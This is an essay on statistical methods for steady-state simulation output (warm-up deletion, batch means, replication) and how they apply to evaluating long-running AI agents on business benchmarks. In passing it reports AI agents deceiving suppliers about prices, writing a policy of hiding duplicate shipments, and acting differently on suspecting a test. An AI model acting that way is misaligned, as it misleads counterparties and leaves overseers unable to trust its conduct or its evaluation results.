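Many of the usual test problems have a bias that fades steadily or stops once, but even in a simple factory the bias can hold steady for a while and then fall. Suppose parts pass through two machines, and the first starts with a large backlog. While it works through the backlog, it sends parts to the second machine at a constant average rate, so the second machine's queue can look settled. Once the backlog is gone, parts reach the second machine more slowly and its queue shrinks to a new level. An analyst who measured only the second queue and stopped before then would mistake the temporary level for the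 steady state.

### The case against deletion

Deletion often makes little difference for one long run from a reasonable starting state. McNickle and colleagues fixed the run lengths in advance and compared results with and without deletion for three kinds of queue, nine loads and two levels of precision. Coverage did not differ significantly in any of the 54 comparisons. It was higher with deletion in 26 and lower in 28.

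Awad and Glynn (2006), in *On an Initial Transient Deletion Rule with Rigorous Theoretical Support*, give a mathematical reason. In a run of length t, the mean squared error is approximately

σ²/t + η/t²

where σ² measures the random variation, here including the dependence between observations, and η depends partly on the starting state. With the rule they studied, deletion changes only η, so its effect becomes negligible as t grows. It may even make η worse.

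*Measuring the Initial Transient* (Wang and Glynn, 2014) approximates a busy queue by a Brownian path that cannot fall below zero. In this approximation, if one run is long enough to estimate the mean queue length to within about 10 percent, the starting state adds no more error than random variation does, even when the initial queue is up to about ten times the mean.

An analyst can also start the simulation in a typical state, which tends to make a warm-up period redundant, as Grassmann (2014) showed in *Factors affecting warm-up periods in discrete event simulation*. Another of Grassmann's papers, *When, and When Not to Use Warm-up Periods in Discrete Event Simulation*, advises against warm-up periods for time averages if a good starting state is available, but accepts them for estimates of sums, where such a state can be hard to find.

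White's 1997 experiments with ten runs per queue, summarised in *Steady State Models and the Initial Transient*, also show how much the queue's starting state matters. When the queue began empty, keeping all the data and using Conway's rule gave almost identical estimates, which were the most accurate. Every deletion rule greatly reduced the bias when the queue began with 100 customers.

### When deletion still helps

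Deletion is more useful when a stopping rule sets the run length. In a queue that starts empty, early waits are shorter and vary less than later ones. Keeping them lowers the variance estimate, so the confidence interval becomes narrow enough to stop the run too soon.

McNickle and colleagues found this effect in queues with a 5 percent precision target. When service times were constant and the server was busy 30 percent of the time, runs averaged 15,948 customers without deletion and 18,539 with it. Coverage was 93.4 percent without deletion and 94.6 percent with it, against a nominal 95 percent. The effect was much smaller in longer runs. For the standard queue with the server busy 90 percent of the time, runs without deletion were about 1.5 percent shorter, and coverage was the same.

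An overfull start can have the opposite effect. At 10 percent load, starting the standard queue with 100 customers and deleting nothing gave coverage close to 100 percent, but it increased the average run from about 46,000 customers to nearly 3 million.

Deletion also matters when an analyst makes many short runs in parallel. Awad and Glynn analysed a rule that Glynn and Iglehart had proposed in 1987:

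1. Finish the run, then pick a moment in it at random and note the state of the system.
2. Find the first time the run was in that state.
3. Delete everything before then.

A state picked this way is approximately a random draw from the steady state, so the remaining data begin from a typical condition. If a queue starts with 113 customers and the randomly chosen state has eight, the rule deletes everything until the queue first falls to eight. With several runs, the analyst picks the state for each run from one of the others.

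For systems with a finite number of states, deleting the warm-up with this rule reduces the bias from order 1/t to order 1/t², where t is the run length. Without deletion, the usual confidence interval stays valid only if the run length grows faster than the number of runs. With the rule, the run length only has to grow faster than the cube root of the number of runs, so an analyst with many processors can finish much sooner. If the rule deletes nearly the whole run, the run was probably too short.

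However, each separate run needs its own warm-up, so White and Robinson argue that deleting one from every run is inefficient. Deleting 726 customers from each of 20 runs would discard 14,520 customers, compared with 726 for one long run. If the runs take place one after another on a single computer, one long run is better, provided that it is representative of the others.

### One steady state, whatever the start

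All these methods assume that the system approaches the same steady state from every starting condition. For the j-th observation and a starting state X₀, Yousefi writes this as follows, where F is the steady-state distribution and j increases without limit:

P(Yⱼ ≤ x | X₀) → F(x), for every x and every X₀

Under this assumption, the influence of the starting state eventually fades, so deleting enough early data removes almost all of it. If different runs can settle at different levels, deleting more data can't correct for that.

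The machine that makes either 10 or 20 parts an hour for an entire run is an extreme example. Each run fluctuates around its own level from the first hour, so there is no early shortfall for Schruben's test to detect, and MSER should delete no more than a few chance extremes. Welch's plot is also flat, at about 15 parts an hour. Plotting the runs separately would make the two levels obvious.

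## Getting an interval from one long run

After an analyst deletes the warm-up, the average of the remaining observations estimates the long-run mean. The usual standard error, s/√n, is wrong for this average because observations in a run depend on one another, as consecutive waits in a queue do.

Alexopoulos and Kim give the variance of the mean of n observations in steady state:

Var(X̄) = (1/n) · [R₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/n) Rⱼ]

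R₀ is the variance of a single observation, Rⱼ is the covariance between observations j places apart, and the sum runs over j from 1 to n − 1. For a long run, the result is close to V/n, where V = R₀ + 2(R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …).

*To Batch or Not to Batch* (Alexopoulos and Goldsman, 2003) uses a first-order autoregressive series as an example. Each observation's distance from the mean is a fixed fraction of the previous one's, plus random variation. If the fraction is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring observations, 0.81 between those two places apart, 0.729 between those three apart, and so on. These correlations add up to 9, so V is (1 + 2 × 9)R₀, or 19 times the variance of a single observation.

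A run of 1,900 such observations therefore has an effective sample size of about 100, meaning that it estimates the mean about as precisely as 100 independent observations would. An analyst who ignores the dependence gets an interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true mean only about 35 percent of the time. The ratio of actual to effective sample size, 19 here, falls to 3 if the correlation is 0.5 and rises to 199 if it is 0.99. For waits in the queue whose server is busy 90 percent of the time, the ratio is about 360, so 10,000 customers are equivalent to about 28 independent observations.

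### Batch means

The batch means method groups the observations into batches long enough to be nearly independent:

1. Divide the n observations into k consecutive batches of m observations each.
2. Calculate the average of each batch, B₁ to Bₖ, and the overall mean X̄.
3. Calculate the variance of the batch averages, s_B² = Σ(Bᵢ − X̄)²/(k − 1).
4. Report X̄ ± t · s_B/√k, with the t multiplier for k results.

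Observations on either side of a boundary between batches are still correlated, but most of a long batch is far from its boundaries.

Suppose an agent runs a simulated business whose daily profit has a standard deviation of $100 and a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next. With 1,900 days of data, the ordinary formula gives an interval of about ±$4.50 around the mean profit. If we group the days into 20 batches of 95, the batch averages have a standard deviation of about $42, which gives an interval of about ±$20.

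Short batches leave too much correlation, while long ones leave too few averages to estimate their variance well. For the same 1,900 days, the formulas from Alexopoulos and Goldsman give:

| Batch size | Number of batches | Correlation between neighbouring averages | Typical standard error, as a share of the true one | t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 0.90 | 23% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.52 | 62% | 1.97 |
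| 50 | 38 | 0.12 | 90% | 2.03 |
| 95 | 20 | 0.06 | 95% | 2.09 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.03 | 97% | 2.26 |
| 380 | 5 | 0.01 | 99% | 2.78 |

*A Concise History of Simulation Output Analysis* (Alexopoulos and Kelton, 2017) reports that Schmeiser concluded in 1982 that 20 to 30 batches are enough in the vast majority of cases. The textbook section *The Batch Means Method* gives Schmeiser's range as 10 to 30, but recommends more than 100 batches for testing whether the batch averages are independent. An analyst can run the test on many small batches, then merge them into fewer, larger ones to compute the interval.

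As a run grows, the simplest rule keeps the number of batches fixed and doubles their size by averaging neighbouring pairs. But the variance estimate then doesn't converge to the true value, so Glynn and Whitt's proof for stopping rules doesn't apply. The estimate does converge, under further conditions, if the size and number of batches both grow as √n. Alexopoulos and Kim warn that this square-root rule often gives low coverage in small samples. ABATCH uses the doubling rule while the batch averages fail a test for independence and the square-root rule once they pass.

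### Deciding when the run is long enough

In 1979, Law and Carson proposed a procedure that extends the run until the correlation between 400 batch averages is below 0.4 and still falling as the batches get longer. It then merges the data into 40 batches and stops if the interval is narrow enough. Their procedure was one of two with good coverage in the 1982 survey *Confidence Intervals for Steady-State Simulations II*.

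*Simulation Run Length Control in the Presence of an Initial Transient* (Heidelberger and Welch, 1983) added a check for the warm-up. Its variance estimate comes from the spectrum, which describes a series as a mixture of fast and slow waves. V is proportional to the spectrum's height at frequency zero, where the waves are infinitely slow. *A Spectral Method for Confidence Interval Generations and Run Length Control* (1981) estimates this height by fitting a regression to the logarithm of the measured spectrum.

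A version of the procedure is available in coda, a package for the statistical language R. R Documentation's *Heidelberger and Welch's convergence diagnostic* describes these steps:

1. Test whether the whole series could come from a process in steady state.
2. If the test fails, delete the first 10 percent and test again, then 20 percent, and so on up to 50 percent.
3. If the series still fails, the run is too short.
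4. If it passes, calculate a 95 percent interval from the remaining data and accept it if the half-width is less than 10 percent of the mean.

If either check fails, the analyst extends the run and repeats the procedure. Heidelberger and Welch advised making the run more than 1.5 times as long each time, so that at least a third of the data is new. This also leaves fewer chances to stop on a variance estimate that happens to be too low.

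In their experiments, the warm-up test reduced bias and shortened runs when the starting state had a strong effect, and did little harm when there was no warm-up. But if the run was short compared with the warm-up, the test could fail to detect the warm-up, making both the estimate and its interval unreliable.

ASAP3, which Steiger, Lada and colleagues (2004), in *Steady-State Simulation Analysis Using ASAP3*, describe, accepts some correlation between batches and corrects for it:

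1. Collect 256 batches of 16 observations and ignore the first four batches.
2. Test whether groups of four consecutive averages follow a joint normal distribution. If they don't, make the batches about 41 percent longer and repeat.
3. Check, with 99 percent confidence, that the correlation between neighbouring averages is below 0.8. If it isn't, use longer batches.
4. Calculate an interval that allows for the remaining correlation.
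5. If the interval is too wide, collect more batches or longer ones and return to step 3.

Batch averages often become approximately normal before they become independent, so ASAP3 doesn't have to wait for independence. Steiger and colleagues tested it 400 times on the queue at 90 percent load, with nominal 95 percent intervals. ABATCH has no stopping rule, so they gave it the same data.

| Target half-width, as a share of the mean | Average customers | Coverage, ASAP3 | Coverage, ABATCH |
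|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31,181 | 91.5% | 81.8% |
| 15% | 140,052 | 95.5% | 87.8% |
| 7.5% | 382,958 | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| 3.75% | 1,341,522 | 93.5% | 93.3% |

The correction matters most in the shorter runs. With over a million customers, the two methods are equally good.

*Skart* (2010), by Tafazzoli and Wilson, also corrects for skewness, the lopsidedness that a few very large values cause. Skart does not stop until the batch averages pass a test for randomness and the corrected interval is narrow enough. The randomness test also determines how much data to delete as warm-up. N-Skart, the fixed-length version, did better than MSER-5 on queues. Neither Skart nor ASAP3 has a proof that its coverage approaches the nominal level as the target shrinks. Alexopoulos and Kelton consider excellent results in practice more important than such a proof, particularly for commercial software.

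An evaluator who pays for every step could instead weigh precision against cost, as in Pasupathy and Yeh (2020), *Risk-Efficient Sequential Simulation Estimators*. If each observation costs c and a squared error of one unit costs A, the best run length is approximately

n* = √(A · V/c)

At this length, the expected cost of error equals the cost of the data. V is unknown, so their rule estimates it from batch means and adds a small allowance to the estimate to prevent early stopping. They proved that the rule's total expected cost approaches the lowest possible as c shrinks relative to A.

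### Several runs with the warm-up deleted

Replication with deletion avoids the problem of dependence. The analyst makes k separate runs, deletes the same number of opening observations from each, and averages the rest of each run. The k averages are independent, so the ordinary t interval applies to them.

The main risk is that some effect of the starting state remains. Extra runs then only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Alexopoulos and Kim note that the deleted portion must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of runs for the interval's coverage to approach the nominal level. Glynn and Heidelberger (1991) worked out how quickly the number of runs, their length and the deletion period can grow relative to one another in *Analysis of Initial Transient Deletion for Replicated Steady-State Simulations*.

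Alexopoulos and Goldsman showed that intervals from many short runs can have poor coverage when no warm-up data is deleted. They added a fading bias to the series with correlation 0.9, then compared 20 separate runs with one run divided into 20 batches of the same length. When the bias at observation j was 1/√j, nominal 95 percent intervals from the separate runs had 51 to 52 percent coverage, even with 2,500 observations per run. Intervals from the one long run had 91 to 93 percent coverage.

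Longer runs didn't help because the bias and the standard error shrank at the same rate. With m observations in each of 20 runs, the bias is about 2/√m and the standard error about 0.97/√m, so the estimate is about two standard errors too high for any m. In one run of 20m observations, the bias is less than half a standard error. When the bias faded faster, as 1/j in the jth observation, separate runs reached 94.5 percent coverage. Separate runs also tend to give better intervals than batches when the process starts in steady state, because their averages are truly independent.

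Glynn (1995) proved in *Some New Results on the Initial Transient Problem* that a few long runs are better than many short ones if the analyst deletes nothing and the total amount of data is large. Deleting the warm-up steps removes much of the bias, but the analyst still has to run them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the evaluator can run the simulated business for 2,000 days in total, and each run has a warm-up of 100 days. One long run leaves 1,900 days of useful data, while 20 runs of 100 days leave none. The fourth column below assumes that every run has the same long-term average profit. The last column assumes that these averages differ between runs, with a standard deviation of $30.

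| Runs | Days per run | Days left after deletion | Standard error, same average | Standard error, different averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,900 | $10.0 | $31.6 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,800 | $10.2 | $23.5 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,500 | $11.1 | $17.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | $13.1 | $16.2 |
| 16 | 125 | 400 | $17.5 | $19.1 |

One long run is best if all runs behave alike, but five runs are almost as precise. If runs differ, one run is the worst choice in the table, and its data can't show that they differ. Batch means would still give a half-width of about $20, but that interval would contain the average over all runs less than half the time.

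When runs differ, the best number of days to keep from each one is approximately √(w · V/τ²), where w is the length of the warm-up and τ² is the between-run variance. In this example that is about 145 days, which means eight runs of 245 days each, including the warm-up. The best length doesn't depend on the budget, so an evaluator with more money should make more runs of the same length. Since τ² is unknown before the evaluation, about five runs would be a sensible start.

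### Automating both approaches

Economists use agent-based models to simulate markets or whole economies in which many households, firms or traders follow their own rules. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, argue that researchers often choose the number of runs and the warm-up period without justification. They cite a survey of 55 such models, most of which lacked acceptable statistical quality, mainly because researchers had run them too few times.

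The MultiVeStA algorithms need only a confidence level and a precision target from the user. The target is the full width of the interval, so the default of 0.1 corresponds to a half-width of 0.05. For an average at a fixed time, such as unemployment in the tenth year, the autoIR algorithm adds runs in blocks of 20 until the interval is narrow enough. If the user wants averages at several times, autoIR stops estimating each one once its interval meets the target.

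For long-run averages, the autoWarmup algorithm starts with a single run of 128 batches of 16 steps each. It ignores the first four batches, then tests whether the averages of the remaining batches look normally distributed and whether the correlation between neighbouring averages is below a threshold, about 0.66 by default. If either test fails, it merges the batches in pairs, doubles the length of the run and tests again. Once both tests pass, it treats everything so far as warm-up. This is cautious, because the effect of the starting state may have ended much earlier.

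The user can then choose between two algorithms:

- autoBM continues the same run and applies batch means. It stops when the averages pass both tests again and the interval, corrected for any remaining correlation, is narrow enough.
- autoRD uses replication with deletion. Each new run is twice as long as the estimated warm-up, and the algorithm deletes the first half. It adds runs in blocks of 20 until the interval is narrow enough.

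At the default settings, autoBM can finish after 4,096 steps, including the warm-up. AutoRD needs at least 2,048 steps to estimate the warm-up and another 81,920 for its first block of runs, but 20 machines can finish that block in the time one machine takes to run 4,096 steps. Vandin and colleagues therefore recommend autoBM when the warm-up is long and autoRD when many processors are available. Running a large economic model on 20 processor cores cut the time for one analysis from 15 days to about 16 hours.

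One test of the steady-state methods used a model of a prediction market, where traders bet on future events, because economists had already derived its long-run behaviour mathematically. An earlier simulation study had misjudged the warm-up and drawn wrong conclusions about prices and how many traders survive. The automated analysis matched the mathematical results. Comparing autoBM and autoRD can also help reveal a process that isn't ergodic.

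AutoRD estimates the warm-up length from one run and uses it for all the others. If some runs take much longer to settle, their averages will still contain warm-up data.

### Which agent data have this form

These methods need a long series of comparable observations from an agent that keeps working, such as its daily profit, its time to handle each request, or its errors per hundred actions. Each error count is already a batch total, but batches that short may not be independent. If profits follow a weekly cycle, each batch should cover a whole number of weeks.

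Requests form such a series only if something carries over from one to the next, such as the agent's notes or a backlog of work. If the agent handles each request in a fresh session with no shared memory, the requests are separate runs, and the evaluator can use the ordinary formula.

A series of the right form can still be too short. One year of Vending-Bench 2 would give 365 daily profits, but ASAP3 starts with 4,096 observations and autoWarmup with 2,048. An evaluator would have to use plain batch means with a few long batches, or make several runs. An agent that handles 500 requests a day would produce enough data for ASAP3's first check in just over eight days.

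Steps inside a short task don't form a suitable series. An agent repairing a software fault might read the report at step 1, search the code at step 5, and run the tests at step 30. These steps involve different work, so they don't vary around a common long-run mean. The run ends when the agent submits its repair, and its length may depend on how well the work goes, because a struggling agent often takes more steps. An evaluator can still count the errors in each run, but each count is a single observation, so an interval requires many runs.

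## Whether an agent has a warm-up phase to delete

Analysts delete a warm-up phase to better estimate a long-run average, but most agent evaluations don't measure one. An agent that repairs a software fault gets a single pass or fail for the whole run. Deleting its first steps would often remove the ones that decided the result, as it would in the pair of Django runs.

### Business simulations with a fixed end

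The same is true of business simulations that score the final bank balance. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated startup to run for a year. The payroll grows and some clients are hostile, so early mistakes compound.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents choose a business idea and start the business in the real world. One agent chose a website for same-day funeral programs, which has made two sales and lost $503. Deleting the first weeks of that run as warm-up would remove the agent's choice of business, even though the later results depend on it.

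Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has a smaller example. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 understated its current supplier's prices to a new supplier, which matched the invented prices. Deleting the first month would remove this negotiation from the data but keep the later profits from the cheaper stock it secured.

Deleting the warm-up can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent loses $400 in its first month and then makes $100 a month, while another makes $80 a month from the start. Over a year, the first makes $700 and the second $960. Without the first month, the first agent looks better, at $100 a month against $80. That comparison suits an owner who plans to keep the agent for many years, but the first agent takes 25 months to catch up.

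Deleting a warm-up phase also causes a problem when some runs fail early. *RetailBench* (2026) has agents manage a simulated shop for up to 180 days and reports one selected run per model. Two models lasted all 180 days, one lasted 130, and the rest only 58 to 73. An evaluator who deleted the first 60 days would lose some of these runs entirely and keep less than two weeks of others, so the average would come mostly from the longer runs. *RetailBench* selected its runs mainly for survival, so typical runs may have been even shorter.

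If bankruptcy is always possible, there may be no useful steady state. With a 2 percent chance of bankruptcy every month, about 30 percent of businesses would still be open after five years, and eventually none would be. An evaluator could estimate the average profit of the businesses that are still open, but that average leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which an owner would presumably want to know.

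### Four kinds of change during a long run

Evaluators who do need a long-run average may see performance change for several reasons, and deletion doesn't suit all of them.

The environment may start empty. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent begins with $500 and has to find its own suppliers, so sales can't level off until it has filled the machine. After that, a steady state is plausible because the machine has limited space and a limited number of passers-by. The opening period matters to a company opening a new shop, but not to one handing an agent an established shop.

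To measure an established shop, the evaluator can stock the shelves before the run begins, which is cheaper than deleting data. By Andon Labs' figures, one simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Deleting the first three months would waste about $26 per run with Sol or $200 with Astra.

The agent's memory may also start empty. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent draws floor plans of 50 apartments in a row, each from about 20 photographs. It keeps a notepad, so it can use what it learned from the first apartment when it reaches the fortieth. An average over all 50 therefore combines scores from when the notepad was empty with scores from when it was full. The improvement should level off once the agent has little left to learn from new apartments.

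A user who plans to keep the agent for years cares mainly about that later level, and an evaluator can reach it sooner by copying a full notepad into each new run. But this also copies bad habits. In the vending machine business, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. It's better to use notes from several runs, because if every run starts with the same notes, the evaluator can't see how much performance depends on which notes an agent wrote.

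Performance may get worse as the context, the text that the model reads before each step, grows. A year of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent's software has to drop or summarise older text. A summary might omit an unpaid invoice that the agent needs later. If the agent can look up the missing facts in its records, performance may rise and fall with each summary around a steady average. If each summary relies on the one before, the agent can't recover lost details and the decline may continue. Because the opening is better than what follows, including it would overstate the later performance that the user cares about. Deleting it helps only if the decline has stopped.

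Finally, the agent may keep learning, either by improving its notes and tools or through further training. It has no steady state while it is learning. The user will probably want to know how good the agent is now and how fast it is improving, and a long-run average gives neither.

Several of these changes can happen at once. Better notes might raise an agent's profit while a crowded context lowers it, so a flat profit curve may only mean that the two effects currently cancel out.

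### How agents perform over a simulated year

The best current agents seem to last a full year without getting worse. Andon Labs reports on its Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard page that the top models use their tools at a consistent rate all year and show no signs of degradation. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 over six.

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November 2026 in a year-long test of AIs running vending machines, according to the Chinese news item *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). The model suspected all year that it was in a test, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Ordering this way lowers profits throughout the run, so deleting a warm-up phase would not remove the effect.

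Other simulations have been harder for agents. *CEO-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a startup to run for 500 days, and most of the leading models it tested struggled to avoid bankruptcy. Its chart of cash over time shows each model's best run, so it doesn't show how a typical run develops. In YC-Bench, only 3 of 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting capital of $200,000. An earlier paper on the simulated shop, also called *RetailBench* (2026), lists the lack of a consistent long-term policy as one of three recurring failures, and an agent that keeps changing its policy may never reach a steady state.

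It is less clear how much of this comes from long contexts. The original *Vending-Bench* found no clear relation between failures and when the model's context filled up. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulates how agents might drift, so its figures reflect its assumptions and are not evidence about real agents. In the simulation, drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and a stability score falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points later.

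In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 recent studies of social simulations that use language models. They warn that simulated characters can become inconsistent over long runs, particularly when their identity and history depend on text that the software retrieves from memory. Variables that the simulation tracks itself, such as a bank balance, don't have this problem.

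Even a perfectly consistent agent would have uneven profits in Vending-Bench 2, because sales depend on the day of the week, the season and the weather. One simulated year contains each season only once, so if profits fall between summer and winter, either the agent or the season could be the cause. To separate the two, an evaluator could run a fixed policy, such as always restocking the same products at the same prices, over the same dates and compare its profits with the agent's.

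### How simulations with language models handle warm-up

No published evaluation of a language model agent appears to have used MSER or a similar rule to delete a warm-up phase. When researchers mention a warm-up, the term can mean preparing the simulation before collecting data.

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network of 20 to 40 agents that ran on different language models. Before the first of 100 steps, every agent had to publish one post and could do nothing else. Otherwise, the site would have started empty, which would have favored whoever posted first. They discarded any run in which fewer than half of the agents on any one model managed to post.

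This gives the simulation a better starting state, but one post per agent doesn't bring the network to a steady state. Posts by agents running the model gpt-oss-20b attracted more comments than random mixing would predict, and the size of this excess changed during the run:

| Model of the commenting agents | Excess in the first quarter of comments | Excess in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 72% | 50% |
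| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50% | 21% |
| GLM-4-32B | 30% | 32% |

Roytburg and Ippolito wanted to know whether the preference for gpt-oss-20b was present from the start or built up because the site promotes popular posts. The declines support their conclusion that it didn't build up. Measuring its long-run size would take longer runs, though, because three of the four figures were still well below where they began and may have been falling. The paper also reports tests of changes to several other settings, but no test that leaves out the forced first post.

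In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, a simulated forum starts with 50 agents and adds more every day. Posts, comments and active users rose steadily over the 30 simulated days, but the main results are totals and averages for the whole period. The average of 37 active users a day is therefore probably too high for the first days and too low for the last. This matters because the study compares the simulation with 30-day periods from a real forum, which didn't restart with 50 users each time. Deleting the first ten days wouldn't fix the comparison, because activity kept growing, but starting with a more typical number of users and posts might.

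For agents that learn, an evaluator can fix the amount of practice in advance. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts at a task and can carry over nothing except its own notes and code. Its score comes from ten scenes it hasn't seen before. The estimand is performance after five practice attempts, which needs no deletion rule to define. More practice might improve the score, but the evaluation doesn't require learning to have stopped.

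Formal warm-up tests are used in conventional agent-based models, where programmed rules control the agents. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (Garrone, 2026) models older people and their carers in a mountain town of 746 inhabitants. The Schruben-Singh-Tierney test gave a warm-up of about 30 hourly steps, after which the simulation typically ran for a month. Assuming a steady state is easier to defend in such models because their agents don't fill a context or write notes.

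### What MSER does with a steady drift

Suppose an evaluator applies MSER to an agent whose daily profit falls by b dollars every day, with random variation of standard deviation σ around that trend. If the rule keeps the last k days, the trend moves profits by bk dollars over those days. Values spread evenly over a range of bk have a variance of b²k²/12, and the random variation adds σ². MSER divides this total by k, so its statistic is approximately

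b²k/12 + σ²/k

Keeping more days increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest at

k = √12 · σ/b, or about 3.46σ/b

Over that many days, the trend moves profits by 3.46σ, whatever its slope. MSER therefore deletes nothing if the drift over the whole run is less than about 3.5σ. If the drift is between 3.5σ and 6.9σ, MSER deletes less than half of the run, so its truncation point passes the usual check of being in the first half.

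| Drift over the whole run | Share deleted | Result | Drift in the kept data | Slope of a fitted line, in standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0% | accepted | 1σ | 6 |
| 3σ | 0% | accepted | 3σ | 17 |
| 5σ | 31% | accepted | 3.5σ | 28 |
| 6.5σ | 47% | accepted | 3.5σ | 36 |
| 10σ | 65% | rejected | – | 55 |

The last column assumes 365 independent daily results. A fitted line easily detects drifts that MSER accepts, because the line's precision improves with more observations, while MSER's limits stay at 3.5σ and 6.9σ however long the run is.

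MSER-5 is stricter because averaging five days at a time reduces the random variation. For independent results, its limits are about 1.5σ and 3.1σ, where σ is the daily standard deviation. It can still report a misleading average. Suppose σ is $100 and expected profit falls over a year from $150 a day to a loss of $100 a day. MSER would typically delete little or nothing and report an average profit of about $25 a day. MSER-5 would delete roughly the first 139 days and report an average loss of about $22 a day. Both would accept the run, even though the agent is losing $100 a day by the end and getting worse.

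So passing MSER doesn't show that an agent has reached a steady state, as Hoad and colleagues' tests on fading biases also suggested.

### Checking for a trend first

Before using any deletion rule, an evaluator can check whether performance is still changing in the second half of the runs:

1. Decide how large a change would matter, such as $15 a day.
2. For each run, subtract the average daily profit in the third quarter from that in the fourth.
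3. Calculate a t interval for the mean of these differences, with one difference per run.
4. Consider deletion only if the whole interval lies between −$15 and +$15.

The check uses the second half because a warm-up would produce a trend in the first half. Each run contributes a single number, so dependence between days is not a problem. If profits vary with the season, the evaluator should first subtract the fixed policy's profits on the same dates.

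Suppose the differences in five runs are −$12, +$5, −$20, −$9 and −$14. Their mean is −$10, and the 95 percent interval runs from −$22 to +$2. The interval contains zero, so the trend is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But a fall of $20 a day is also consistent with the data, so the evaluator can't treat the business as settled. More runs would narrow the interval, and longer ones would give the business more time to settle.

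A single run requires more care. In the example where MSER accepted a fall of $250 a day, a fitted line would have a slope about 14 standard errors from zero if the daily results were independent. If the random variation had a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, the slope would be only about 3 standard errors from zero. The trend would still be visible, but the ordinary regression formula, which assumes independence, would greatly overstate the evidence for it.

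### Reporting performance over time

If performance keeps changing, the evaluator can report it over time. The simplest way is to divide the year into quarters and give the average profit for each, with a t interval across runs. This requires no steady state or truncation point, and a reader who cares only about the later months can look at the later quarters.

Profit per quarter is more informative than the bank balance, because the balance includes everything earned and spent since the start. In an Andon Labs chart published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), GPT-5.5's balance overtakes Claude Fable 5's late in the simulated year. A shorter evaluation would have put Claude Fable 5 ahead. GPT-5.5 must also have earned more while it was catching up, which could matter more than the final balance to someone choosing an agent for a second year.

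The evaluator should choose a small number of periods in advance. With five runs, the t multiplier for a single 95 percent interval is 2.78. It rises to 4.31 if the intervals for four quarters must all be correct at once, and to 5.89 for twelve months, which more than doubles the width of each interval.

Runs that go bankrupt should stay in the averages, with a profit of zero in every later quarter. If the evaluator drops them, average profit may appear to rise during the year only because the weakest runs are no longer counted. Reporting the share of runs still in business at the end of each quarter also helps, since a modest average profit could come from steady trading in every run or from high profits in a few survivors.

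## When separate runs settle into different behaviour

An agent's success rate may settle in every run, but at different levels in different runs. Suppose a customer-service agent keeps notes and relies on them for all later requests. In 70 percent of runs, its early notes describe the refund system correctly, and it then resolves 90 percent of requests. In the other 30 percent, it writes down a wrong rule, never corrects it, and resolves only 20 percent. The mean success rate over runs is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69.

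An evaluator who makes a single long run will not find that number, however long the run lasts. Typical 95 percent intervals would be:

| Requests in the run | If the notes are right | If the notes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.894 to 0.906 | 0.192 to 0.208 |

Using batch means or deleting a warm-up phase would not solve this problem.

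### Stationary but not ergodic

Once its notes are in place, the customer-service agent reaches a steady state, formally called stationarity. Across many runs, it would resolve the 500th request about 69 percent of the time, and the 5,000th just as often.

Ergodicity also requires that a single run show the same average as many runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial on agents that learn from rewards, define it as follows. If r(i, t) is the reward at step t of run i, then

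lim (1/N) Σⱼ r(j, t) = lim (1/T) Σₖ r(i, k)

with probability 1, for every step t and every run i. The left side averages N runs at one step, the right side averages T steps of one run, and N and T grow without limit.

A process with a warm-up phase fails this definition because the left side changes during the warm-up. Baumann and colleagues therefore add a weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, which compares the long-run average with the average over runs at late steps only. A queue that starts empty can be asymptotically ergodic, but the customer-service agent is not, because its runs never settle into the same behaviour.

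Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the older definition from measure theory, in which a process is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1. An invariant set is one that the process never enters from outside and never leaves once inside. In the example, the runs with wrong notes form an invariant set with probability 0.3. By Birkhoff's theorem (1931), the average over one run of an ergodic process converges to the expected value. In a stationary process that isn't ergodic, the average still converges, but to the mean of whichever invariant set the run is in, which is why the single-run intervals above look so orderly.

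Some systems can be shown to be ergodic from their structure alone. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Baumann and colleagues prove that a chain with finitely many states gives asymptotically ergodic rewards under two conditions. First, every run must end up in the same recurrent class, a group of states that can all reach one another and that the process can't leave. Second, the chain must not move through that class in a fixed cycle. The customer-service agent has two recurrent classes, one for each set of notes.

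### Ruin, memory and compounding

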